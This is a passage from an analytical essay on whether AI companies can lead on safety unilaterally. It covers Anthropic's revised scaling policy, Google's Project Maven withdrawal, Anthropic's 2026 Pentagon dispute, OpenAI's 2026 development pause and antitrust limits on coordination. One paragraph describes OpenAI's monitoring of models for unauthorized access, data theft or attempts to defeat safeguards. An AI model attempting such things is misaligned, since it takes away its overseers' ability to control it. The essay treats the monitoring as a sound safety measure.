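| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead resembles the race model in which a leader takes as much care as its lead allows. Its promise to match careful competitors follows a weakest-link rule, since one careless competitor cancels it. If each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance of showing strong protections, this promise would apply 41% of the time. The promise to copy a better safeguard may do the most good in practice, because a single competitor can trigger it.

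Many critics saw the revision as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes it as abandoning many earlier commitments and treats it as a question of trust. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. GovAI notes that many people thought the promise to pause was binding, despite the escape clause, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

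Besides its weakest-link argument, Anthropic replies that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals it will grade itself on. In April it added that it might pause even in situations its three promises don't cover.

GovAI viewed the revision negatively at first but came to view it more favourably. It had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it prefers an honest policy to one that a company would ignore when the time came. It still worries that rivals will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks. GovAI also argues that if the underlying problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

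That defence is fairly persuasive about the old promise, but it doesn't restore the value of the next one. In Hermalin's model, a leader persuades others by making a sacrifice. Anthropic dropped its promise before keeping it required one, so rivals learned little about how much the company valued a pause.

Other companies did not rush to copy the retreat. Two months later, Google raised the level of security it recommends for models that people could misuse, according to the review of its framework. One company's revision is weak evidence either way, especially since Google may have planned it long before the retreat.

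### Refusing a military customer

A company can also refuse to sell its AI for whole categories of work. Google had a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. After thousands of employees protested in 2018, Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following year. The AI principles it published in June 2018 ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. Google said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

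Other companies took on the work, and Maven grew without Google. Palantir became a main supplier of its software and in 2024 won a contract for it worth up to $480 million. Google's example didn't persuade its largest rivals. Microsoft and Amazon said publicly in 2018 that they would keep serving the US military. Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications. In February 2025, Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from those principles.

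Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in 2026 was narrower. Claude already ran on the department's classified networks, and Anthropic wanted to keep the work. The department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human.

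The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the classified networks. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software and agreed to run its models only in the cloud. A few days later, after criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance.

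Whether Anthropic's refusal achieved anything depends on how well OpenAI's limits hold. The department replaced Anthropic almost at once, so the refusal didn't keep AI out of any military work for long. But if OpenAI's terms prevent the two uses that Anthropic refused, the harm from those uses didn't shift to OpenAI, and the dispute may have helped OpenAI obtain those terms. If the law is the only effective limit, nearly all of that harm could still happen through OpenAI's models.

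The potential cost to Anthropic was much larger than the contract, which was worth up to $200 million. The company told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. A company that refuses a government risks punishment as well as the lost sale that a DNA supplier faces when it turns away a buyer. That risk raises *c* and gives rivals a reason not to follow.

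### Slowing development itself

Of the ways an AI developer can go first, slowing down requires the greatest sacrifice. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI briefly did so that summer.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing model development: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that the upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Many other experiments had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems.

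The new safeguards also have a running cost. Software now monitors models for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of one of the most serious alerts, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

OpenAI's decision to slow down shows that a leading developer can do so without waiting for its rivals, at least for a while. But OpenAI had a strong private reason, since it wanted to protect its own systems and avoid another incident. Its decision is weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay mainly for the public's benefit.

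On 28 July, three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, for an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could help even a company that wants to slow down by itself, if they let it check whether others are slowing down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their best AI models.

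In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out what a law could require. Leading developers would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

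The waiting period could slow a developer considerably. If a developer needed 180 days to build each new model and could make no progress on the next one while it waited, a 60-day wait would cut its pace by 25% and a 90-day wait by 33%. In practice, it could keep working with older models, so the delay would be shorter. Each leading developer would also lose less ground under a rule that bound them all than under a voluntary wait, though developers the rule didn't cover could still catch up.

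David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make regulation serve the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, as it is for a DNA screening law, but a rule limited to the most capable models would mostly burden the companies asking for it.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check.

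Such an agreement could be illegal. US antitrust law is strict with competitors that agree to limit what they produce, because customers usually end up with higher prices or worse products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

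In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to exchange test methods or warnings about dangerous abilities. It would probably give less protection to a joint decision to delay products, which is much closer to the conduct antitrust law is meant to stop.

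A company can slow down on its own, as OpenAI did in August, without any agreement. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections is also unilateral, but applying it requires evidence about unreleased models, and exchanging that evidence privately could look like coordination. Public reports and outside evaluators would be safer sources. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because US courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for laws that would restrict competition.
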